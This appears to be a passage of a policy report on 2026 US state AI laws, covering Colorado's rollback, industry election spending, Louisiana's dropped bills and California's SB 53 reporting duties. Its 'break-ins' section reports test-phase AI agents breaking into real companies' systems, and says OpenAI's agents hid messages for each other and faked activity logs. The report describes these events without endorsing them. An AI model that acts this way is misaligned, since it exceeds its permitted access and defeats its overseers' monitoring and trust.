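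Local businesses that use AI may have influenced Colorado's AI rules more than AI developers did. A law on frontier AI burdens a handful of companies, but SB 24-205 put duties on employers, banks, landlords and hospitals in the state that used AI for important decisions. These businesses pay state taxes, employ voters and know their legislators. A state with few AI developers can therefore still have many politically influential businesses with a stake in AI rules.

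On April 9, 2026 xAI sued Weiser in federal court to block the law. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes a company based in Palo Alto with no offices in Colorado. It argued that the law covered Grok, its chatbot, because other people could use Grok to screen résumés or process mortgage documents. It made five main claims:

- The law violated the First Amendment by forcing xAI to change what Grok says to match the state's views on subjects such as racial justice.
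- It regulated conduct entirely outside Colorado, which the dormant commerce clause forbids.
- Its burden on interstate commerce far outweighed its local benefits.
- Terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" were too vague to obey.
- It violated the Equal Protection Clause by treating some discrimination as acceptable.

The last claim rests on an exception in the law's definition of discrimination, which allowed the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the case on that ground. The Justice Department (2026) argued that it was unconstitutional to require companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting efforts to promote diversity. One of its officials said the law made companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology." As Bullock noted, nothing in the law required a false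 output, but the diversity exception was a real weakness in court.

The department sought to join the case as a party, a larger commitment than the statement of interest it later filed against Minnesota. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called the intervention the administration's first move in court to limit state AI regulation. Colorado offered little resistance. Weiser joined xAI and the department in asking the judge to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might soon replace the law. The judge then protected companies from penalties for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.

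On May 14 Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which passed with support from both parties. It drops the duty of care, the risk-management policies, the impact assessments and the definition of algorithmic discrimination that xAI had attacked. From January 1, 2027, developers of decision-making systems must give deployers basic documentation, such as intended uses, known limitations and the kinds of training data used. Deployers must tell people when such a system will materially influence an important decision about them.

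If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable." Companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, the grace period that trade groups had sought in California. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, which funds two-fifths of one position.

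The exemptions in Colorado's act suggest who had objected to it. Health providers covered by federal privacy law are exempt from most of the act, except in hiring. Insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant, and lenders can rely on the notices that federal law already requires. General-purpose chatbots fall outside the act if their makers don't market them for important decisions and their usage policies prohibit that use. xAI could probably exempt Grok by adopting such a policy.

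The replacement also added a rule that a developer can't use a contract to make customers who deploy its system pay for discrimination the system caused, at least when they used it as intended.

The lawsuit's contribution is unclear. Colorado's legislators had failed for two years to agree on a revision and, according to xAI's complaint, had not even introduced a bill that session by April 9. They passed one about a month later. But the session was about to end and the old law would have taken effect in June, so they had a deadline anyway. At most, the federal government helped end a law that Colorado's governor had never much liked.

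The case was still pending in October 2026, when Weiser's office scheduled a hearing on rules for the new act (Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The discrimination claims would be of little use against the frontier laws, which contain no similar exception. The compelled-speech claim could be more useful, because frontier laws also require companies to publish information. But requiring a company to describe its safety plan is much less intrusive than telling it what its chatbot may say, as xAI says Colorado's law does.

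### Money in state races

AI companies and their executives became major election donors in 2026. The best-known group is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs funded in part by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money to support or oppose candidates. The group says it supports candidates who favor a "national framework" for AI, a phrase NOTUS describes as industry code for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

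By late June it had raised over $100 million and backed candidates in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Anthropic backs the rival network, Public First. Meta has committed $45 million to a separate committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, according to Particle News.

Most of the visible fights were over seats in Congress, but money also went to state candidates. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026), citing the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, reported that more than $20 million had reached state races by August, mostly from Meta and Google. The money was concentrated in Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas. Only two of those states have frontier AI laws, so the companies are apparently also spending to prevent new ones. Leading the Future's first endorsements for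 state legislatures, in April, all went to Republicans, according to The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future* (2026). The network has also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida (WYSU, 2026), where Governor DeSantis spent the year promoting an AI bill.

The results so far don't show that spending reliably defeats supporters of regulation. The most expensive test was the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress, where the two sides spent $27 million (Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The main target was Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act in the state assembly. He lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, who rejected both sides. The same night in Utah, Doug Fiefia, whose frontier bill the White House had opposed, won his primary. In Illinois in March, La Shawn Ford, a state representative who had supported regulating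 AI, won a Democratic primary for Congress. Fortune (2026) judged the results of tech spending there mixed.

A loss like Bores's can still discourage other legislators, who don't know whether the money made the difference and may not want to risk facing it themselves. Candidates know who paid for the ads, but most of the ads don't mention AI. Voters therefore aren't choosing between positions on AI, and a victory for an industry-backed candidate is weak evidence of what the public wants.

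### One rule or a ceiling?

Companies that fought SB 1047 may have come to accept state frontier laws because they want a single rule, and would rather get it from a state they know than deal with fifty legislatures. Another possible explanation is that they want early, weak laws to become the norm so that later legislatures don't go beyond them.

OpenAI's behavior supports the first explanation. It complained about inconsistent rules in 2025 and then, in 2026, wanted more states to copy Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, which also implies that a developer can mostly comply with all of them at once. But a wish for uniformity doesn't explain why OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, when no other state had a frontier law. The bill's requirements clearly mattered as well.

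It is also unclear how much fifty different sets of rules would cost companies. An executive at the consulting firm KPMG told S&P Global that most large companies build their AI programs around international standards instead of individual state laws. KPMG had not significantly changed its own framework since 2023, despite thousands of proposed regulatory changes. But its clients mostly use AI rather than develop frontier models, and a developer that had to run different safety tests for different states would have more reason to complain.

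The ceiling explanation fits New York, where a stricter bill ended up close to California's. SB 53 itself sets a ceiling within California by barring cities and counties from passing their own rules on frontier models. The national framework that Leading the Future is campaigning for would set one for the states. The main evidence against the explanation is Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic supported a law stricter than California's.

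The two explanations overlap, and different companies have different aims. Anthropic cautiously favored SB 1047 even when it included audits, so it can hardly have been waiting for a weak law. OpenAI looks more like it is hedging, because it supported Illinois's law while its president donated to a group that wants to stop states from regulating. A shared state rule is the next best option if Congress doesn't act, and Congress will probably override the state rules if it does. Meta praised SB 53 while spending heavily on state politics.

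So far, companies have accepted state laws that make them publish plans, report incidents and hire auditors to check whether they keep their own promises. Most resisted SB 1047, which would have stopped them from releasing a dangerous model. California's planned mandatory safety standards could revive that kind of requirement. If the companies that welcomed SB 53 argue that it already does enough, the ceiling explanation will look much stronger.

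## Which harms the surviving laws address

Federal pressure seems to have changed what state AI laws are about more than which states pass them. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that by July 1, 2026, 69 percent of states under full Democratic control and 61 percent of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law that year. The total was 29 states, down from 39 at the same point in 2025. Federal pressure explains only part of the drop, because Texas, North Dakota, Nevada and Montana hold no regular session in even-numbered years (Babwah Brennen, Mohammed et al., 2025, *State Technology Policy Report 2025*).

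The two groups of states don't differ clearly in broadband money either. States that had passed an AI law had an average BEAD allocation of $742 million, and the rest had $921 million. Babwah Brennen calculates that counting California, which was widely expected to pass an AI law later in the year, would reverse the order, with averages of $874 million for states with a law and $780 million for the rest. Whole allocations are a crude measure of what a state could lose, though, and the comparison treats a ban on fake nude pictures the same as an audit requirement for AI developers.

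### What Washington leaves alone

The December 2025 executive order named subjects that federal law should leave to the states, including child safety and "AI compute and data center infrastructure." Fortune (2026) reported that the White House has said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. The White House repeated the exemption for children in its March 2026 policy framework. In defending that framework, the administration attacks "woke" laws in Democratic states. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, gives Colorado's AI act and New York's RAISE Act as examples.

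The exemptions only describe what the administration would ask Congress to spare, so a legislator can't rely on them in a dispute over a grant. They are also vague where it matters most, because many bills protect children by imposing duties on AI companies.

Utah's HB 286 was one of these bills, and Tennessee had another. Republican state senator Ken Yager's bill combined transparency duties for AI companies with protections for younger users, and had "Child Protection" in its title. On April 7, Yager told a committee that the White House had called that morning and that the resulting amendment would "delete some portions of the bill," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House also pressured Nebraska over a Republican bill on risk management and transparency. In March, Florida lawmakers weakened a data-center bill after the administration objected to it.

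In practice, laws that punish people for misusing AI have met little resistance, while laws that impose duties on the companies that build or sell it have drawn opposition.

### Louisiana's 2026 session

Louisiana's legislators began filing AI bills in February 2026, two months after the order, apparently without worrying about it. They "started to hear the grumblings after the bills were filed," said Representative Vincent Cox, a Republican, in Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats*. Senate President Cameron Henry, also a Republican, spoke by phone twice with the White House. Some legislators said Governor Jeff Landry's office had asked them to withdraw their bills. Landry's spokesperson declined to comment.

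The session opened on March 9 with nearly 20 AI bills. About three weeks later, six legislators confirmed that they were shelving seven of them, and two more were undecided. The abandoned bills would have:

- limited the use of AI in decisions about health insurance coverage
- limited its use in medical treatment
- required employers to disclose AI used in employment decisions
- banned AI copies of a person's identity or artistic work without permission
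- limited how chatbots could interact with children

The last of these covered a subject the White House had just said it would leave to the states. Legislators had no official list to check their bills against, because the Commerce Department's guidance was still pending on April 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026).

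The sponsors said they dropped their bills to protect broadband funding. Senator Jay Luneau, a Democrat, dropped the health insurance bill, SB 246, after learning that it might put broadband funds at risk. Cox gave up two bills, one protecting musicians from AI imitations and one on hiring, and said: "As much as I like my bills, our rural parishes need broadband." But the order's BEAD condition threatened only the leftover funds, not the network itself (BIZ Magazine, 2026). Cox may have misunderstood the threat, or may not have trusted the administration to withhold only the leftover funds.

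By the end of March, only three AI bills had reached a vote in either chamber. All three concerned sexual images of minors and passed unanimously. "We're passing child safety bills," Henry said. Five legislators from both parties were still pursuing at least six other bills, including ones on mental health chatbots, political ads and the use of surveillance data to charge customers different prices.

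The Louisiana House of Representatives' *Session Wrap* (2026) lists six AI bills that had passed both chambers when the legislature adjourned on June 1, and all six are now law.

Three of the laws deal with sexual images. SB 42 and SB 110 ban using AI to make child sexual abuse material and using a child's image to train a model for that purpose. HB 119 sets a sentence of five to 20 years for knowingly creating or possessing AI-generated material that shows a minor in sexual conduct, according to Phelps Dunbar's *Louisiana Targets AI Use in Political Communications and Digital Content* (2026). HB 119 also makes it a felony to possess or share sexually explicit AI images of a person without their consent. The bill followed a case in Lafourche Parish, where a middle school student allegedly made fake nude pictures of classmates.

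Two more laws cover elections. HB 639 requires campaign robocalls that imitate a public figure's voice to disclose at the start that they use AI, and HB 459 requires a similar disclosure in political ads that fake a candidate's image or voice. The administration had not publicly exempted elections, so the federal exemptions can't fully explain which bills passed. Politicians have an interest in stopping fakes of themselves, and no large industry in Louisiana depends on making them.

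The sixth law, HB 475, is the only one that regulates how a business or profession uses AI in its ordinary work, and legislators weakened it before passing it. Louisiana Legislature's *HB 475 Original* (2026) would have required a doctor to get a patient's verbal consent before recording a visit for AI transcription. Under the final Louisiana Legislature's *Act 649 (HB 475)* (2026), the doctor only has to tell the patient. A doctor who doesn't may face discipline from a licensing board, but patients can sue only over gross negligence or willful misconduct.

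HB 475 and the 19 bills in LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* make 20 in all:

| Subject | Bills filed | On the House's list of bills passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images and other deepfakes | 5 | 3 |
| Election calls and ads | 2 | 2 |
| Everything else | 13 | 1 |

The House's list is selective, so the last row may be missing a minor bill. Even so, the legislature passed six of 20 AI bills, a higher share than the country's 2025 rate of about 12 percent. A researcher who counted only enacted laws would conclude that the federal threat had no effect in Louisiana.

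Louisiana legislators also removed a reference to AI from the state's new data privacy act. The bill originally required companies that process personal data for others to help secure data handled "by an artificial intelligence system," wording taken from a Texas law. The Senate passed it 36 to 0, but a House committee then deleted the phrase. Lee, Loring and colleagues (2026), in *Louisiana Becomes the Twenty-Second Privacy State*, describe the deletion as a choice about whether to name AI in law at all. They don't trace it to the White House, and the committee made other changes that favored business at the same time.

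### The pattern across states

Of the 144 AI laws that states passed in 2025, 67 were about deepfakes, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. That is more than one per state, so deepfakes are probably the one AI harm that nearly every legislature has dealt with. Most of these laws punish the person who makes or shares the fake. A few put duties on websites. A Texas law, for example, gives them 72 hours to take down a sexual deepfake after a request.

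Only 28 of the 144 laws put duties on private companies that build or use AI. The firm's earlier analysis, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), names 26 of these, which makes it possible to sort them by subject and by the party that controlled the state:

| Subject of the duty | Democratic states | Republican states | Divided (Nevada) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care, including therapy and nursing | 5 | 3 | 1 |
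| Chatbots, and telling people they are dealing with AI | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sexual deepfakes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pricing and rent-setting software | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic risk | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Intentional discrimination, self-harm and crime | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hiring | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Democratic states passed 16 of these laws, eight of them in California, and Republican states passed eight. Without California, Democratic and Republican states passed the same number, although Republicans controlled more states. The list ends on November 21, 2025, so it leaves out New York's RAISE Act.

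Chatbot laws spread fastest in 2026. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, and enacted 14 by July 1. Only California and New York had passed such laws in 2025. Six Democratic and eight Republican states did so in 2026, by Babwah Brennen's count, which includes similar laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) has a stricter list, which also includes six Democratic newcomers but only four Republican ones: Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. The laws typically require companies to disclose that the chatbot isn't human, protect minors, and have a plan for users in crisis. Republican bills were more likely to include strict age checks and parental oversight. In October, New York went further and banned "unsafe" chatbot behavior toward children (Associated Press,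 *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

Republican states were most willing to put duties on AI companies in the subject with the clearest federal exemption. The exemption probably helped, but the laws could have spread without it, because parents in every state were worried about chatbots.

AI rules for health care also have support in both parties. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts 20 states that enacted AI laws affecting health care in 2026, although seven of them did so at least partly through chatbot rules. At least six of the year's laws restrict how health insurers use AI, including laws in Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington. Nebraska and Texas had passed such laws the year before. Several Republican states had therefore already acted on the subject of Louisiana's insurance bill, and Iowa did so while facing the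 same executive order. The order left officials such as Landry and Henry to decide how seriously to take it, so states could respond differently.

Discrimination is the harm that states have most clearly abandoned. All of the dozens of comprehensive bills against algorithmic discrimination failed in 2025. Virginia's came closest, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it. Colorado then greatly weakened its own law in 2026. Most of this happened before the December order, so the threat to broadband money can't have caused it. Babwah Brennen and colleagues partly blame the administration's wider campaign against diversity programs, which made the subject politically toxic for Republicans, and Colorado's difficulties probably discouraged Democrats. Texas bans AI that discriminates on purpose, but an unequal result isn't enough to prove intent under its law. Biased software usually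 produces unequal results without anyone intending them, so the Texas ban will rarely apply.

Protection for job applicants is almost as thin. None of the 26 laws on MultiState's list covers hiring. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) reports that six of 13 employment bills had become law by June 2025, but names none of them. Its data also show no enacted law on sexual images at that date, which is hard to reconcile with MultiState's total five months later. Applicants rejected by software have rights in a few places, such as Illinois for AI-reviewed video interviews and, from January 2027, Colorado.

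Only the three rich Democratic states with frontier laws have addressed catastrophic misuse. Babwah Brennen and colleagues think the 2025 push for a moratorium spurred some Democratic states to act, including New York, so federal hostility may have added frontier laws in states that could afford them while discouraging others. In MultiState's 2025 list, only California and New York imposed duties on pricing and rent-setting software, but Babwah Brennen notes that Republican Nebraska limited AI-enabled dynamic pricing in 2026.

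Hardly any state has dealt with AI failures in essential services. Nevada bars utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency. A Louisiana bill on AI risks to the state's infrastructure, SB 474, failed.

Some harms are left out before anyone writes a bill. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed reports from all 18 state AI committees that had published one and scored how deeply each discussed benefits and risks. The reports dwelt on benefits more than risks in every sector, and their discussion of risks tended to be brief and vague. A legislature that relies on such a report will start with a short list of harms, whatever Washington does.

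### Were the withdrawn bills any good?

A defender of the federal policy could argue that the threat mostly stopped bills that should have failed. Fewer than 15 percent of all state bills normally become law. Some of Louisiana's AI bills were also expensive. Legislative staff estimated that one on fairness in insurance would add about $1 million in spending. According to a memo against SB 246 quoted by BIZ Magazine, the bill would put Louisiana at a competitive disadvantage and duplicate work better left to Congress. Henry had also heard that regulating AI could disrupt hospitals that already used it.

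Any of these could be a good reason to vote against a bill, but sponsors withdrew several of the bills before a committee could weigh such reasons. The sponsors said they still liked the bills and were withdrawing them because of the broadband money. If legislators had been dropping bills for being badly written, they would probably also have dropped a few on sexual images or elections in that first month, and there is no sign that they did.

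The surviving bills may have been easier to write. Adding AI-generated pictures to an existing crime takes a few sentences, and almost nobody will testify against it. A rule on when an insurer may rely on software has to define the software, the decision and the human review, and insurers will contest each definition. That difference would explain some of the pattern in every state, including those the White House never called, but not why Iowa managed to write a rule on insurers' use of software and Louisiana stopped trying.

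### Rules that cross state lines

When only three states regulate a harm, how many people their laws protect depends on whom the laws regulate. A developer usually offers the same model everywhere, so if SB 53 leads it to fix a dangerous flaw, people in Louisiana benefit as much as Californians. A California rule on developers can therefore protect some 340 million people nationwide, though only about 39 million live in the state.

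A state's rule on hospitals, landlords or employers usually protects only the people who deal with them in that state. When Iowa limits how its health insurers may use AI, a patient in Louisiana benefits only if an insurer that operates in both states uses the same system in each. National insurers might do that, but a landlord with twenty apartments in Shreveport has no reason to follow Iowa law.

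Chatbot rules fall in between. A company can give every user the safeguards that Georgia requires, or check where users live and turn the safeguards on only in the twelve states with chatbot laws. Building one version is cheaper, but age checks drive users away, so companies have a reason to limit the checks to states that require them.

Only three states have catastrophic-risk laws, but that is less of a problem than it seems, as long as those laws are good and Congress leaves them alone. When a state lacks rules on discrimination, hiring or insurance, other states' laws can't fill the gap. Most of the bills that Louisiana's legislators gave up addressed these local issues.

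Older and more general laws fill some of the gap. Louisiana's privacy act, which takes effect in January 2027, no longer mentions AI but still lets people opt out of profiling used for important decisions about loans, housing, insurance and health care. The act defines profiling as "solely automated" processing, so a company might avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. If a company ignores a request, the person can complain to the attorney general but can't sue.

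## What safety evidence the state laws produce

Besides protecting people, state AI laws can produce evidence that other governments use to write their own rules. Developer evidence is what a law makes AI companies reveal about their models and safety practices. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois designed their frontier laws to produce this kind of evidence. Deployment evidence comes from the use of AI in particular places, such as hospitals, schools and workplaces. Rules on hiring and lending software can produce it, but few of them have survived.

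*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem behind California's SB 53. AI changes so quickly that early rules may be wrong, but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose what they do, and gives the state some power to check. The account is sympathetic, since co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the working group whose advice SB 53 follows and has since joined Anthropic. But it suggests the law can fairly be judged by whether California learns things it would not otherwise have known and can check what companies tell it. SB 53 did poorly on both counts in its first eleven months.

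### What companies reveal, and to whom

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force during 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, so any safety evidence the laws have produced so far comes from SB 53.

| Channel | Who receives it | What the public can see | Public output by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Everyone | The plan, with redactions | Plans from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others |
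| Model transparency report | Everyone | The report, with redactions | Often part of a longer document about the model |
| Summary of risks from internal use | State office | Nothing | None |
| Incident report | State office | A yearly anonymized summary | None; California's first is due in 2027 |
| Whistleblower disclosure | Managers, attorney general or federal authorities | A yearly anonymized summary in California | None; the first is due in 2027 |
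| Audit (Illinois only) | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | None; the duty begins in 2028 |

Safety plans are the easiest evidence to judge because anyone can read them. Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, according to TensorFeed, an AI news site. OpenAI followed on May 28, 2026 with a document that matches its practices to SB 53 and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI Publishes Governance Framework as AI Regulation Bites*. Both companies already had public safety policies. The major developers now keep two documents, according to TensorFeed: a voluntary policy that they can revise at any time and a compliance framework tied to the law. California can fine a company for breaking its compliance framework but probably not for breaking its voluntary policy, so a cautious lawyer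 would put the boldest promises in the voluntary policy.

The model transparency reports add little new evidence. A developer must describe a new frontier model's abilities and permitted uses and give the public a way to get in touch, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Another law firm, ZwillGen, says developers can meet this duty by publishing a system card, the document on abilities and test results that they usually release with a new model. Developers were publishing system cards long before SB 53, so it is hard to tell which parts of a 2026 card exist because of the law. SB 53's bigger contribution may be its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives readers a little more reason to believe the cards.

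California gets some information that the public doesn't. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a portal where developers submit incident reports and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public can also report incidents there. An incident report needs only the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, lets the office share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

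The public can't request those reports and may not learn much from the yearly summaries. Because very few companies train frontier models, if California's first summary describes one incident, readers may guess the company from the news, or the office may have to remove so much detail that they learn almost nothing. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity or public safety. Even a report of zero incidents would still be informative, given what happened in 2026.

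Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps, but SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. An engineer on another team who finds a problem may not qualify. Reports from covered employees are also exempt from public-records requests, so a warning that prompts no action may never become public.

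New York may eventually get more safety evidence from its law than California does. Its new office will collect reports from large developers, assess the developers, and publish an annual report, according to Government Technology. Illinois will send incident reports to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), so the office that can sue will see them directly. But Illinois won't start receiving quarterly risk summaries until January 2028, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026).

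### Is anyone complying?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in violation of its own safety commitments. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance." SB 53 invites such disputes because the company writes its own plan and is the first to interpret it. The watchdog's accusation is not a finding, and six months later the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was still unclear whether anyone was complying.

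Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment, because the law produces statements of what companies intend instead of proof of what they did. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the report by Governor Newsom's working group: "Transparency alone is insufficient." The advocacy group was arguing against adopting SB 53 nationally, so it had a reason to stress the law's faults, but it is right about the lack of proof. Until Illinois's audits begin, no state requires anyone outside a company to check whether the company follows its safety plan.

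### The 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The news prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told a joint hearing on August 10 that the company found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organizations' systems, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

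Anthropic had disclosed a fourth by September 9, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta confirmed a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed that its model had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

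Legislators had passed SB 53 partly to learn about events like these, but the law seems not to have required a report of any of them. An analysis for the California Assembly lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the 2026 events compare with them as follows:

- **Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury.** No public account of these events describes this.
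- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The harm came nowhere near the law's threshold.
- **Loss of control that causes death or injury.** Nobody was hurt. Guru also said that Claude had not broken out of anything, because the test had internet access by mistake, so Anthropic might dispute that it lost control at all.
- **A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.** Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

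OpenAI's case is harder to dismiss on the last point. According to a report by the research group METR, described by Mission Local, some of OpenAI's agents left hidden messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception arguably doesn't apply. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law also requires deception to have materially raised the risk of catastrophe, and it is less clear whether the agents' deception did.

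Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at the hearing that OpenAI's incident had not met the reporting threshold, but did not say which part of the definition it failed to meet. Bauer-Kahan described the test for loss of control as death or serious injury to 50 people or $1 billion in damage, which is stricter than the actual test. This confusion suggests that developers may also struggle to work out what they have to report.

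No report to a state about any of these events is publicly known. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the portal had received any reports, Snow gave no number. He said that the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosures were voluntary and that his office was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. A company may still have reported confidentially, which the law allows. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, but they would probably have made no difference, because they define an incident in nearly the same way, though they give companies less time to report one.

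Voluntary disclosure worked better than the law here. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' own accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53. OpenAI's announcement also led Anthropic to look for similar cases, which a confidential report to an emergency office would not have done.

But when disclosure is voluntary, the company chooses what to reveal. Mission Local reported that in early September Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, from May, that the company had not made public. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but only over 18 days in June and July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Illinois's law would at least require an auditor to check whether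 the company followed its own safety plan, and would let the auditor read unredacted documents.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the OpenAI break-in, and that investigation may produce more evidence than any of SB 53's reporting duties. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, since developers probably deal with many small security problems every week, but AI agents breaking into another company without anyone directing them is not routine.

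In August, OpenAI asked California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The next month, Newsom ordered a review, citing AI agents defeating companies' security protocols (State of California, 2026, *Executive Order N-9-26*). That review led to the state's November proposals, which would expand incident reporting, let the state order an emergency shutdown, and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California. The proposals are recommendations, so developers have no new duty to report yet.

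### What the computing threshold misses

All these duties depend on whether a model counts as a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less. Some of those models had advanced the state of the art.

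In all three states the count includes later fine-tuning. Illinois's bill, in the version that the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* sets out, also names reinforcement learning (training by reward) and "other material modifications" to an earlier model. In an invented example, a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on a base model and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning:

$$7 \times 10^{25} + 2 \times 10^{25} = 9 \times 10^{25} < 10^{26}$$

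The statutes don't cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 for further training, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model.

This rule stops a company from avoiding the law by splitting one big training run into several small ones. But a company can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation, and the definition doesn't mention the computing used for the larger model. The small model could therefore gain many of the larger one's abilities and stay under the limit.

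Better training methods also shrink the law's coverage. A model that took 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train last year might take half as many now, and the law would no longer cover it.

Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has ever trained one model above the threshold, as Kaplan's "most" suggests it has. But SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports only for individual models above the threshold. If Kaplan counted computing the way the statutes do, California did not require a transparency report for most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a company under more commercial pressure could stop.

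The same gap affects incident reporting. At the August hearing, Guru said that one of the models in Anthropic's break-ins was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but doesn't require it, so Anthropic would have had no duty to report what that model did, even if it had injured someone. Guru asked legislators to consider whether the threshold was still right.

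Outsiders can't easily check which models the law covers. Developers rarely publish their computing totals, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. A journalist who relied on those estimates might wrongly accuse a company of failing to file a required report.

A lower threshold would cover some of the missing models, along with many harmless ones. A threshold based on what a model can do would fit the purpose better, but someone would have to test the model before anyone knew whether the law applied. California's November proposals avoid part of the problem by recommending baseline standards for all AI developers. The state's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027, and Kaplan's article gives it a good reason to recommend a change.

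### What New York City learned about hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires some *users* of AI to publish evidence. Employers that rely on certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and must post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it picks 100 of 400 women and 100 of 250 men, the selection rates are 25 and 40 percent, and the impact ratio for women is 25 / 40, or about 0.63. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might use the figure in a discrimination lawsuit.

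In the law's first months, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. These results are hard to interpret because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, might think its tool falls outside the law, or might be breaking the law.

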